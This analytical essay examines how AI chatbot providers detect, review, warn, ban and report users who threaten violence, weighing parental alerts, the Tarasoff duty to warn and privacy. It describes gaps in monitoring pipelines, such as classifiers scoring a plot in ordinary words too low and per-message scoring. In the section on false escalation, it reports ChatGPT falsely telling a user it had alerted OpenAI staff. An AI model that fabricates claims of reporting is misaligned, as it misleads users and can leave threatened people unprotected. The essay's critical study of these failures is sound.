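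It's not clear why people clicked so much more often on Ahmia. They may have felt safer asking for help where nobody could identify them. If so, the rates from Google and Pornhub are a better guide for ChatGPT, where a logged-in user has good reason to think the company knows who he is.

*Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (Insoll, Scanlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider literature and calls warnings promising, but notes gaps in the research. That is a fair summary of these studies too. Warnings deter some people at the moment they read them, but it is much less certain how long the effect lasts or whether fewer children are abused as a result.

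### Why planned violence may be different

When a warning on a pornography site stops a man from clicking, it prevents a step in the offense itself, because he doesn't get the material there. Martin's offense would happen in a warehouse, so a warning could stop him from asking about the door without changing his plan. Researchers who measured the warning's effect by counting questions would record that as a success.

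The men in the experiments weren't committed to anything, either. They had been reading about muscles when an advertisement caught their attention, and a warning gave them a reason to reconsider. Umbach and colleagues cite a review that found such messages can work particularly well on people at an early stage. Someone who has held a grievance for months and chosen a day is well past that stage. The legal warnings also rely on fear of getting caught, which means little to an attacker who expects to die.

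The message would also have to change. An offer of confidential help makes sense to a man who is ashamed of what he was about to look at, but Martin isn't ashamed. He thinks he is the one who has been wronged, and he could see a screen about the harm he might do to his supervisor as taking her side.

Search terms for abuse material are fairly distinctive, but Umbach and colleagues note that Google's message still sometimes reaches people who are only looking up a news story. Talk of violence is far more ambiguous, so a warning about murder would go to a great many people who had never considered it. Users who keep getting undeserved warnings learn to dismiss them.

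The findings may apply best to people in the early stages of moving toward violence, such as a teenager who has become fascinated by school shooters and hasn't thought about where it is leading. He is much more like the men on the bodybuilding site than Martin is. A short warning with an offer of help is worth trying for him, and a provider could randomize the wording across thousands of such users without denying any of them help. The experiments give little reason to rely on a warning for someone who has a target and a date.

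### When a warning teaches someone to hide

Prichard and colleagues counted it as a success when a man closed his browser after seeing the message about internet addresses. If he were planning an attack, the same reaction could make him harder to stop. Martin might conclude that the company is watching, delete his chats, and ask the rest of his questions elsewhere. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) points out that sexual predators already evade platforms' monitoring, even though platforms remove their content and close their accounts. There's no obvious reason to expect would-be attackers to be less adaptable.

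An engaging refusal has the same drawback, since Martin learns from it that his remark about Monday caused concern. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping the wording general. It might tell him that the conversation broke the rules on violence and give him a helpline, without listing the messages that raised suspicion. But harmless users can't easily correct a misunderstanding if they don't know what it was.

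Choosing when to warn a user helps more than keeping the warning vague. If the signs are serious, a reviewer should ideally read the week's conversations before the provider sends any formal warning, while Martin is still writing freely. In milder cases the provider can warn first and lose very little, because most of these users have nothing to hide and no investigation would have followed anyway.

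### Pausing the account

A pause temporarily locks the user out of everything. OpenAI hasn't said how many chats ended for violence lead to a pause or how long it lasts. Since ChatGPT ends the chats automatically, software may well impose the pause too, though the announcement doesn't rule out that a person decides.

A temporary suspension is presumably meant to give anger time to fade, as it often does. But if OpenAI pauses Martin's account for 24 hours at 10 p.m. on Saturday, he regains access at 10 p.m. on Sunday, eight hours before the supervisor's shift starts. The pause would cover most of the time in which anyone might have talked him out of violence.

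A pause is more useful if staff spend the day on the case. They can read the conversations and decide what to do while the model can't help Martin by mistake, but they see nothing new from him in that time. If nobody reviews the case, the pause amounts to a penalty of lost time, which is usually minor for a harmless person unless they have a deadline that day.

OpenAI keeps some support open during its child-safety pause, and this would be worth copying for suspected violent plots. A paused user could still reach a helpline, or perhaps a restricted version of the model that discusses only the crisis. The provider could then stop dangerous help without cutting the user off from all help.

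### Banning the user

A human normally reviews a case before a user is banned. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for the use of its tools to assist violence, and it aims to revoke access as soon as it determines that a user has committed a bannable offense. It also says that enforcement makes clear to users that they have broken its rules, but it doesn't say whether it tells them which messages did so.

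The only thing a ban reliably does is stop the provider's own model from helping through that account. This has some value because chatbots have often failed external tests, and a provider that leaves a dangerous user's account open is relying on its model to refuse every time.

A ban also stops the provider from learning more about Martin. Suppose the reviewers put the chance that he will attack at 5% (another invented figure), and consider that enough for a ban but too little to call the police. They ban him on Saturday. On Sunday he buys a gun. With his account still open, he would have asked the model a question that revealed the purchase. Instead he asks nobody, or asks another company's chatbot, and the reviewers' estimate stays at 5%. They can't wait for more evidence before deciding whether to call the police, because they have closed the account it would have come from.

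A ban stops the provider from seeing what the user says next, which matters a good deal if the provider flags on weak evidence and reports only on strong evidence. Such a provider will suspect many users enough to ban them but not enough to report them. If it bans them before considering a referral, it may never get the extra evidence. Reviewers should decide on the ban and the referral together, and count losing sight of the user as a drawback of a ban. In a few cases, they might reasonably leave the account open for some hours with the model on its strictest settings. This is uncomfortable, and it makes sense only if someone is watching the account and can call the police quickly.

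Banned users can also come back. OpenAI's checks for other accounts can fail, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account. Outsiders can't tell how common this is. Bot Mutiny notes that the October announcement gave no figures for bans, pauses, ended chats or banned users who returned. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 with "relevant data" for the second half of 2026. It would be useful for the report to include the number of banned users OpenAI later caught with new accounts, though that would leave out anyone it didn't catch.

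If Martin moves to a competitor, the new provider will have no record of Tuesday's threat. Technology companies already share signals about child sexual exploitation across their platforms through a program called Lantern, which OpenAI recently joined. A similar exchange for violent threats would make it harder for users like Martin to start afresh elsewhere. It would also spread mistakes, because a novelist whom one company wrongly banned might come under suspicion at the others.

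### Appealing

The user has to start an appeal. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is the wrong phrase if the aim is to find mistakes. In its April statement, OpenAI doesn't say who reviews them, how long it takes or how often the user wins. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's conclusion would be a better check than the same person looking again.

If Martin was writing a story, he can send the draft with an appeal, but only if he knows which messages were flagged. Vague wording that avoids tipping off a plotter therefore makes it harder for an innocent user to clear himself. A provider could keep the first warning vague and give specifics after it has banned the user and decided whether to contact the police, when explaining carries less risk. Even then, quoting the messages would show a determined person what to avoid next time.

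An appeal can also help the provider because it is one of the few ways a banned user gives it new information. Staff should read an angry appeal alongside the original conversation and check whether the appeal contains a new threat. They shouldn't treat the lack of an appeal as an admission, because plenty of harmless people would rather open an account with another company than explain why they were reading about workplace shootings.

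## Alerting parents, trusted contacts or intended victims

When OpenAI bans an adult like Martin, nobody close to him hears about it. If he were 15 and had linked his account to his mother's, she would get a message. She could lock up a gun or sit with him through Sunday night, which a company can't do. She could also make things worse, and OpenAI would know almost nothing about her.

### What OpenAI's alerts cover

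OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) first announced plans to alert parents when a teenager was in "acute distress". The alerts started that September and covered only harm to the teenager. In July 2026, the company extended them to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Adults got a separate feature, the trusted contact, in May 2026.

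| Alert | What triggers it | What the recipient learns | Threats to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a parent, about distress | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating | The type of concern and where to find support | No |
| To a parent, about violence | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence | That the account is closed, and which rule the teenager broke | Yes, but only after a ban |
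| To an adult's trusted contact | Reviewers find signs of a serious suicide risk | That suicide came up in a worrying way | No |

None of these alerts includes any of the conversation. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes the alert about violence, which tells the parent of an "important update" about the child's account and links to a longer message saying that OpenAI deactivated the account under its rules on acts of violence. In a July update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

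According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers assess every concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. The review of deactivations "may differ", so it is less clear who checks alerts about them. A person has probably seen the case before a parent is told, since staff normally look at a case before a ban.

The case for telling parents is strongest when there is a gun in the house. A 2019 US Secret Service study of attacks on American schools found that about three-quarters of the attackers who used guns got them from the home of a parent or another close relative. Parents who are told only that their child broke a rule about violence still have enough information to check the gun cabinet.

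The boy's mother doesn't know whom he threatened, though. Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs Moonshot, a violence-prevention company that advised OpenAI, called notifying a parent "with a route to more context" a critical first step. But OpenAI's support staff can't give parents the transcript. If the boy had written about a particular classmate, his mother couldn't warn that family unless he told her the name. OpenAI could reveal a little more without sharing his conversations, for instance by saying that the threat concerned someone at school.

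Teenagers can also switch the alerts off by unlinking the accounts. The parent is told about the unlinking, which may itself be a warning sign, but gets no safety alerts afterwards. The violence alert also arrives late, because it is sent only if an account is deactivated. A boy whose chats keep ending because he is fixated on past attackers may still have his account, so his parent may not be alerted at the stage when a parent might help most. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is working on notifying parents when it pauses an account for repeated discussion of violence.

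OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a procedure in which a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides whether to notify the contact.

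Telling users first is considerate when they are a danger to themselves, because they may call for help before anyone else has to. If they are planning an attack, telling them first would give them time to hide the plan or attack sooner. The trusted-contact feature also depends on users' cooperation, since they choose the contact and can remove that person at any time.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* limits the alerts to suicide, but some attackers are also suicidal. If Martin wrote on Saturday that he didn't expect to outlive Monday, his brother might learn that he had talked about suicide but hear nothing about the danger to the supervisor. The brother might then drive over and prevent both deaths, or he might talk with Martin only about suicide and leave reassured while the supervisor was still in danger.

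### Whether the alerts arrive

In a test published in November 2026, campaigners from CCDH posed as children in distress. They also checked whether OpenAI notified parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, and in almost all cases it didn't, according to Newsroom America. The simulated users included a 13-year-old for whom ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter. Newsroom America doesn't report how many accounts CCDH had linked to a parent's, how long the researchers waited for an alert, or any reply from OpenAI.

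OpenAI did reply to a similar test a month earlier. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and got no alerts. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute concluded that the system responds to accumulated history instead of the severity of what a teenager writes.

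ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI's help page warns that alerts can take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked. Both explanations predict no alerts on new accounts and alerts on old ones. Testers could distinguish between them by linking a new account, waiting two days and only then writing something alarming.

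Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the result sound worse than it may have been. A parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message, so 450 prompts spread over a few dozen accounts would justify a few dozen alerts at most, though two is still poor. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media also found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours later. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, which would, if anything, give it a motive to be lenient.

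These tests concerned self-harm and eating disorders. To test the violence alert, researchers would have to get a linked teenage account banned for threats and see whether the parent received an alert.

### What the court required in Tarasoff

OpenAI's alerts do not go to the person a user has threatened. American therapists have had to consider warning such people since the California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976.

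In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at the university hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, decided he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

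Her parents sued, and the court let their claim against the therapists proceed. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or someone likely to tell them, notifying the police, or taking other reasonable steps. People usually call this the duty to warn, though a warning is just one way to meet it.

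Warning the victim can work where calling the police fails, and vice versa. Moore did call the police, but Tarasoff remained in as much danger as before. If she had known, she could have avoided Poddar, and her brother, whom Poddar had persuaded to share an apartment with him, might have reconsidered. But a victim can't search a suspect's home, as the police may be able to, and a warning may leave her frightened for months over a threat that was never serious.

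Sometimes a threat doesn't identify a particular person to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, and did so after the county released him. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, since the county could hardly have warned every family there. A planned mass shooting often raises the same problem, which leaves the police as the ones to alert.

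State laws have since diverged. California protects therapists from damages if they make reasonable efforts to reach both the victim and the police. Ohio gives therapists options that include hospitalizing the patient or starting a treatment plan with a second opinion. The Texas supreme court refused to create any duty in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), noting that the confidentiality statute let therapists tell medical staff or the police but not the threatened person. Washington's supreme court extended the duty in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named. Other states permit a warning without requiring one.

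### The concealment argument and the Edwards study

In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark predicted that the ruling would lead to more violence. He argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid therapy or hide their worst thoughts, leaving therapists unable to treat them. Later critics added that therapists who feared lawsuits would avoid patients with a violent past. By this argument, a duty to warn can lead to more deaths than the warnings prevent.

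In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by 5%. States adopted their laws at different times, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a mandatory duty with changes elsewhere over the same years. The fixed-effects model controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country.

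That is a very large effect for a rule about therapy. Suppose that people who are in therapy, or would be without the law, commit 10% of homicides (an invented figure, and probably too high). Their homicides would have to rise by 50% for total homicides to rise by 5%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that something else explains part of the increase. Many states adopted their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade was driving up homicide sooner and faster in some places than in others, and a fixed-effects model can't control for a change like that. Legislators may also have acted after shocking murders, when violence in their state was already rising.

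The comparison itself may also mislead, because economists have since shown that this method can go wrong when places adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades. Early adopters then serve as the comparison group for later ones. Edwards used homicide totals, so the study can't show whether patients concealed more, therapists turned more people away, or neither happened. The study is a good reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular estimate of the effect.

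### Whether a provider is in the therapist's position

The court based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient, because American law doesn't generally make people responsible for controlling strangers. Martin has a user agreement with OpenAI, but he hasn't sought treatment from the company, and nobody there has examined him or can question him at a later appointment. OpenAI does have an exact record of what he typed late on Saturday night, which most therapists wouldn't have.

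Identifying the victim is harder. Martin never names the supervisor when he threatens her. The complaint he drafted on Monday probably names her and the warehouse, so a reviewer who read the whole week's conversations could identify her. Many users won't have written such a document. Even with a name, staff would have to find her number, avoid frightening another woman with the same name, and persuade her that a caller from an AI company isn't running a scam. If they called the warehouse instead, Martin's former employer would hear an unproven accusation about him while considering his complaint.

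The police can do most of this better, because they can confirm who she is and she is more likely to believe them. It therefore makes sense for a provider to warn the victim directly mainly when the police can't or won't act and staff are confident they have the right person. OpenAI wrote in April that in sensitive cases it may contact "others who are best positioned to help", but it didn't say whether that could include a victim.

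The concealment argument applies only partly to chatbots. A patient who leaves therapy loses treatment that might have made him less dangerous, but nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot makes anyone less violent, so a user who leaves may lose less. However, leaving a chatbot is far easier, because Martin could open a different one in a minute, while finding a new therapist takes weeks.

The concern that therapists will avoid patients may apply more strongly to AI companies. A company that feared lawsuits over missed warnings could have its models end any angry conversation, and it would lose little money by doing so. If the duty covered only threats the company knew about, the company would also have a reason to stop looking for them. Unlike a therapist, who has to listen to patients to treat them, a company can run a chatbot without reading its conversations.

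### When the contact is part of the danger

A boy might write night after night that he wants to kill his father, who beats him, and OpenAI might ban him for threats. Only one parent can link to his account, and if that parent is the father, the alert goes to him. The father won't see the messages, but he will know that his son has been writing about violence, and he can demand to know what he wrote. OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't mention any exception for this case. A reviewer who has read the conversation could spot the problem, which is a good reason to have a person decide whether to send each violence alert.

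Adults face a similar problem with their partners. A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as her trusted contact, then use an alert about suicide against her in a custody dispute. If providers extended such alerts to violence, a warning meant for a threatened woman might also go to a phone or email account that her partner reads.

Other contacts side with the user. A father may share his son's hatred of the school, or may have bought him the gun. In November 2021, a high school in Oxford, Michigan, called in the parents of Ethan Crumbley, a 15-year-old who had drawn a gun and a bleeding body on a worksheet. His parents declined to take him home and didn't mention that his father had bought him a pistol four days earlier. Nobody searched his backpack, which held the pistol, and that afternoon he shot and killed four students. Juries later convicted both parents of involuntary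 manslaughter.

The school had told the people most likely to know about the gun, but it did not involve the police. A provider that alerts a parent can make the same mistake if its staff then treat the case as someone else's responsibility. Staff can't see whether the parent opened the message or checked the gun cabinet. If they have banned the child, they also lose later chats that may have revealed that the parent didn't check. Reviewers who have enough evidence to justify a police referral should therefore make one, whether or not they also alert a parent.

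## How conversations reach human reviewers

Someone at the company has to read a conversation before the company can share a suspicion with anyone outside. OpenAI has more than a billion users, so its staff won't come across Martin's chats by chance. Software has to flag them first, and a reviewer then has to see enough of the week's chats to understand them.

### OpenAI's policy of August 2025

OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, is mostly about users in mental distress, but one paragraph covers danger to other people. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its usage policies reads them. The team can ban accounts or take other action. If the reviewers conclude that a user is about to do someone else serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer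 the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time.

The reviewers have to establish whether someone is "planning to harm others." The software has only Martin's words and account activity, so at most it detects that he writes like someone who might be planning harm. The specialized pipeline is presumably a separate queue, which would let reviewers reach a possible murder plot without first working through spam and fake accounts.

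In the same post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and usually scores how strongly it fits, had rated the content as less severe than it was. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. These classifiers were used to block content rather than to choose cases for reviewers, but if the software that chooses cases makes the same mistake, no reviewer sees the conversation.

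### Why OpenAI treated self-harm differently

OpenAI's stated reason was privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy alone can't explain why threats to others are treated differently from suicidal statements, because a man who writes that he wants to kill his supervisor is confiding something just as private as a man who writes that he wants to die. A better explanation is that the model can still offer the suicidal man help directly. The supervisor isn't in the conversation and doesn't know about the danger, and the police may be the only people who can protect her.

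Sending police can also be a poor response to a suicidal person. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai collected reactions to the policy that August. Many readers warned that armed officers with little training in de-escalation often make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai added that police had killed a man earlier that year during a crisis involving a chatbot. The concealment argument from *Tarasoff* also applies here, since a user who expects a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot.

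Because of the exemption, some people will kill themselves whom officers could have reached. Facebook made the opposite choice in 2017, when it began using software to find posts about suicide and having staff contact local emergency services. OpenAI narrowed its exemption within weeks. In September 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

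Some cases involve both self-harm and violence. If Martin writes that he will kill the supervisor and then himself, the software could send the conversation to self-harm reviewers, who may not consider contacting the police. OpenAI hasn't explained how it sorts such cases. The safest rule would be to treat any threat to another person as a violence case, whatever else the message contains.

### From a flag to an investigation

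OpenAI gave a much fuller account in April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Messages and account behavior | A flag, or nothing | A plan in ordinary words scores low, and a crime novel scores high |
| First human review | The flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and patterns over time | Dismissal, lower priority, a ban or further review | The reviewer doesn't see the message that explains the others |
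| In-depth investigation | Cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm | An assessment of overall risk, which may lead to a referral | Staff and experts misjudge someone they know only from text |

OpenAI lists several detection tools that suit different problems. A blocklist catches words, links or other items that staff have already listed. Hash matching converts a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known files, so it could spot a known abuse image but not a sentence Martin has just written. A classifier can score new sentences. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can assess several messages together to judge whether "the last shift she ever runs" refers to a retirement or a killing.

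Reasoning models cost more to run, so a provider might run a cheap classifier on every conversation and a reasoning model only on those the classifier flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether it combines them this way. If it does, the reasoning model can't catch anything the classifier misses.

The result also depends on whether the software scores each message separately or a whole week together. Suppose it flags anything above 70 out of 100, and Martin's messages from Monday to Saturday score 5, 45, 30 and 60 (invented figures). If the software scores them separately, none reaches a reviewer. If it scores them together, the week might well pass 70, and the provider would flag Martin without lowering the threshold for anyone else. OpenAI analyzes users' behavior as well as their messages, which suggests it does some of this, but it hasn't said how far back its software looks.

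Reviewers have to judge whether a user broke the rules and whether he may commit violence, two questions that are easy to confuse. A bored teenager who asks for bomb instructions breaks the rules but is usually harmless. Martin's question about police response times may break no rule, yet it makes him look more dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as trained on its usage policies, which prepares them to judge whether a user broke the rules. Assessing danger takes a different skill, and some reviewers are probably much better at one task than the other.

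OpenAI also limits reviewers' access to user information, which can make it harder for them to judge a flag in context. A reviewer who opened only Saturday's chat would miss both the complaint letter and Tuesday's threat. OpenAI says reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time, but it doesn't say whether they can open every chat on the account or only those the software selects.

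Reviewers can give a case lower priority instead of dismissing it. This makes sense if the software returns the case to them when the user writes something new. Otherwise, a low-priority case can sit in a queue until it is too late for a review to help. OpenAI doesn't describe what happens to these cases.

OpenAI reserves the in-depth investigation for a small share of cases. Staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria, which presumably means they consider the same points in every case. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The August 2025 account mentions no stage beyond the small review team, which could ban a user or decide that a case justified a referral. OpenAI may have added the investigation afterwards, or it may only have explained more of what it already did.

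An extra stage gives a harmless user another chance to be cleared, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to review trusted-contact cases about suicide in under an hour. It has published no such target for threats against other people, though an hour's delay can matter just as much in those cases.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta publish

Anthropic seems to use a similar sequence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases that the company reported to the police in 2026. In Florida, according to the arrest report, automated monitoring flagged a woman's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, a human team read them because they were so severe, and Anthropic then contacted law enforcement. In San Francisco, a man wrote on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified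 the police at nine the following Tuesday morning.

That delay is surprisingly long for a threat involving a weapon and a named target. The software may have been slow to flag the messages, the flag may have gone unreviewed over the weekend, or staff may have spent the time investigating. The man said he was joking, and as of early September the police hadn't arrested him. If Martin's case had taken as long, counting from Saturday, no one would have called until after his supervisor had finished Monday's shift.

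Brinsa accepts that Anthropic should have reported both people, but objects to how little the company discloses. Anthropic's policies cover what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to flagged conversations that staff don't report. In 2025 Anthropic did tell users that it may keep conversations for up to two years if they are flagged for breaking its rules, so a conversation may stay on file even after staff dismiss the flag.

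Google and Meta have told users that people may read their chats, but this disclosure does not explain how a threat reaches the police. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for Gemini said that human reviewers read some conversations and that Google could keep those conversations for up to three years, separated from the user's account. Much of that review is meant to improve the product. A reviewer who found Martin's messages without his name attached would struggle to report him. Meta's terms for its AI services allowed both automated and human review of conversations, but Meta does not have the conversations to review when people download its Llama models and run them elsewhere.

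Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno have looked for the missing steps. Their paper, *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, was published on 23 November 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to Brinsa, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish on their websites. Including Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot ERNIE Bot, extends the comparison beyond American providers. Published material can show what a user could find out before typing something alarming, but it can't establish how staff behave, since a company may follow careful procedures it has never published or fail to follow those it has.

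In an earlier paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), Aaronson and Moreno argued that AI systems are opaque and that accountability for them is spread among executives and system designers. A review process spreads accountability among more people. If nobody reports Martin and he attacks, the engineer who set the detection threshold, the reviewer who dismissed the flag and the manager who wrote the criteria can each blame someone else. A record of who made each decision, and on what evidence, would make that harder.

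OpenAI has published more about its process than the other companies here, but outsiders can't learn how many conversations its software flags, how many people review them, what share they dismiss, or what the structured criteria contain. OpenAI is also the only source for what it has published. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted by Santa Clara University). OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report will have the same limitation unless someone outside the company can check the figures.

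### When a chatbot only claims to have raised the alarm

A provider scans what the user and the model have written with separate software, and the model takes no part in deciding what that software flags for human review. A model could also escalate a case itself, but only if the provider has given it a tool for sending the conversation to staff. Without that tool, it can still falsely claim to have sent a report.

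Allan Brooks, a Canadian, got such a message in 2025. Over roughly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged him to believe that he had made important mathematical discoveries. When Brooks realized that they were worthless, he demanded that ChatGPT report the episode to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. Brooks asked for proof, and ChatGPT wrote that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical internal alert. With Brooks's permission, Adler later studied the transcripts, which ran to more than a million words.

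These claims were false. Futurism reports that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether OpenAI's software had flagged the conversation. Brooks was unusually careful and asked for proof, but ChatGPT could only give him more text, and the evidence it produced was also false.

Adler told Fortune, in a comment quoted by Winsome Marketing, that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks, who has since sued the company in California according to the Tech Justice Law Project, also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and got generic replies. A provider can therefore have a working detector and still miss a case if the detector's output doesn't reach a person who can act on it.

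Brooks hadn't threatened anyone, but in a case of planned violence the same false claim could get someone killed. Suppose the supervisor pastes Martin's threats into ChatGPT and asks what to do, and it replies that it has alerted OpenAI's safety team. She may reasonably assume that OpenAI is handling the threats and not call the police. According to Futurism, Adler recommends that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do. An honest reply to the supervisor would be that the chatbot can't report anything, that perhaps nobody will ever read the conversation, and that she should call the police herself.

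If Martin asks whether anyone reads his chats, the model owes him an honest answer too, and shouldn't promise that they are private. It can say that it doesn't know whether software has flagged this one, and that staff may read it if so.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell et al.) says that some Claude models working inside Anthropic have direct ways to escalate concerns. Many businesses also give their customer-service chatbots a tool for handing a conversation to a human agent, but that agent works for the business, not for the company that made the model. As far as public documents show, no major consumer chatbot has a tool for sending a suspected plot to the provider's trust-and-safety staff.

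Such a tool might catch some cases that the scanning software misses, since the model already has the conversation in its context, but a model can be a poor judge of a conversation it is part of. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable over long exchanges. The model that had praised Brooks's mathematics for weeks was badly placed to recognize a problem, and a model that had sided with Martin from Monday to Saturday might be no better. Separate software that reads the exchange afresh doesn't have this weakness. A provider that built an escalation tool would therefore be wise to use it as an additional source of flags and keep the scanning software running.

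### The privacy objection

To find one person like Martin, the provider's software has to examine the conversations of very many people who have threatened nobody. Much of the anger Al-Sibai recorded in August 2025 was about this scanning. Altman had recently argued that people talking to ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, and OpenAI's policy seemed to contradict him.

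The comparison with therapists gives each side a little support. Therapists' confidentiality has exceptions for dangerous patients, so a promise of similar privacy needn't rule out every referral. But a therapist learns of a threat because a patient tells them directly. Nobody uses software to scan every therapist's notes for patients to report, and *Tarasoff* doesn't support doing so.

Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out to Al-Sibai's readers that criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes, and that a lack of confidentiality could cause problems for them. A lawyer who asks for help with a client's account of a stabbing could trigger a flag. Even if a reviewer quickly dismisses the flag, they will have read material that the client expected only the lawyer to see.

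Other critics expected the monitoring to expand. Charles McGuinness, a software developer, cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about technology companies' cooperation with American surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI was already passing material to the government. Al-Sibai's article contains no evidence that it was. The milder prediction, that OpenAI would notify more people about more kinds of risk, has proved more accurate. The company has since said it may call the authorities about suicidal teenagers, and has announced alerts to parents about violence and alerts to adults' trusted contacts. Each change has a plausible safety reason, but users could not rely on the August policy as a fixed limit.

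Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, replied that the policy was a predictable result of the pressure on OpenAI. People had sued the company and campaigned against it over what unwell users did, and had got the guardrails they asked for. This explains why OpenAI acted, but whether stopping a few attacks justifies scanning everyone's conversations is still an open question.

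OpenAI hadn't answered Al-Sibai's questions when the article appeared. In April 2026 it addressed some of the concerns, saying that reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems, and must follow confidentiality and data-protection requirements. These measures make a reviewer less likely to copy Martin's chats or gossip about them. They don't help someone who objects to any stranger reading their chats, and they don't limit the scanning.

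Stronger protection would include a record of every conversation a reviewer opens, checks by someone outside the review team, and early deletion of dismissed cases. But a remark that seemed harmless when it was reviewed may help explain a later one, and early deletion would remove it. A provider could compromise by keeping dismissed material for a few weeks to compare it with later conversations, then deleting it.

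### Business services that staff can't read

Some of OpenAI's business customers are exempt from this kind of review. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products connect through an interface called the API. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. Approved customers can instead have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request, so its staff can't review them.

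Under zero data retention, software could still check each exchange as it happened, but it couldn't compare a question asked one day with a threat made on another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find a pattern, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

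OpenAI's current arrangements differ mainly in what a reviewer could read:

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Can OpenAI staff read a flagged conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Default API service | In OpenAI's logs, normally for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Only if the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted in OpenAI's systems | Only if the law requires it |
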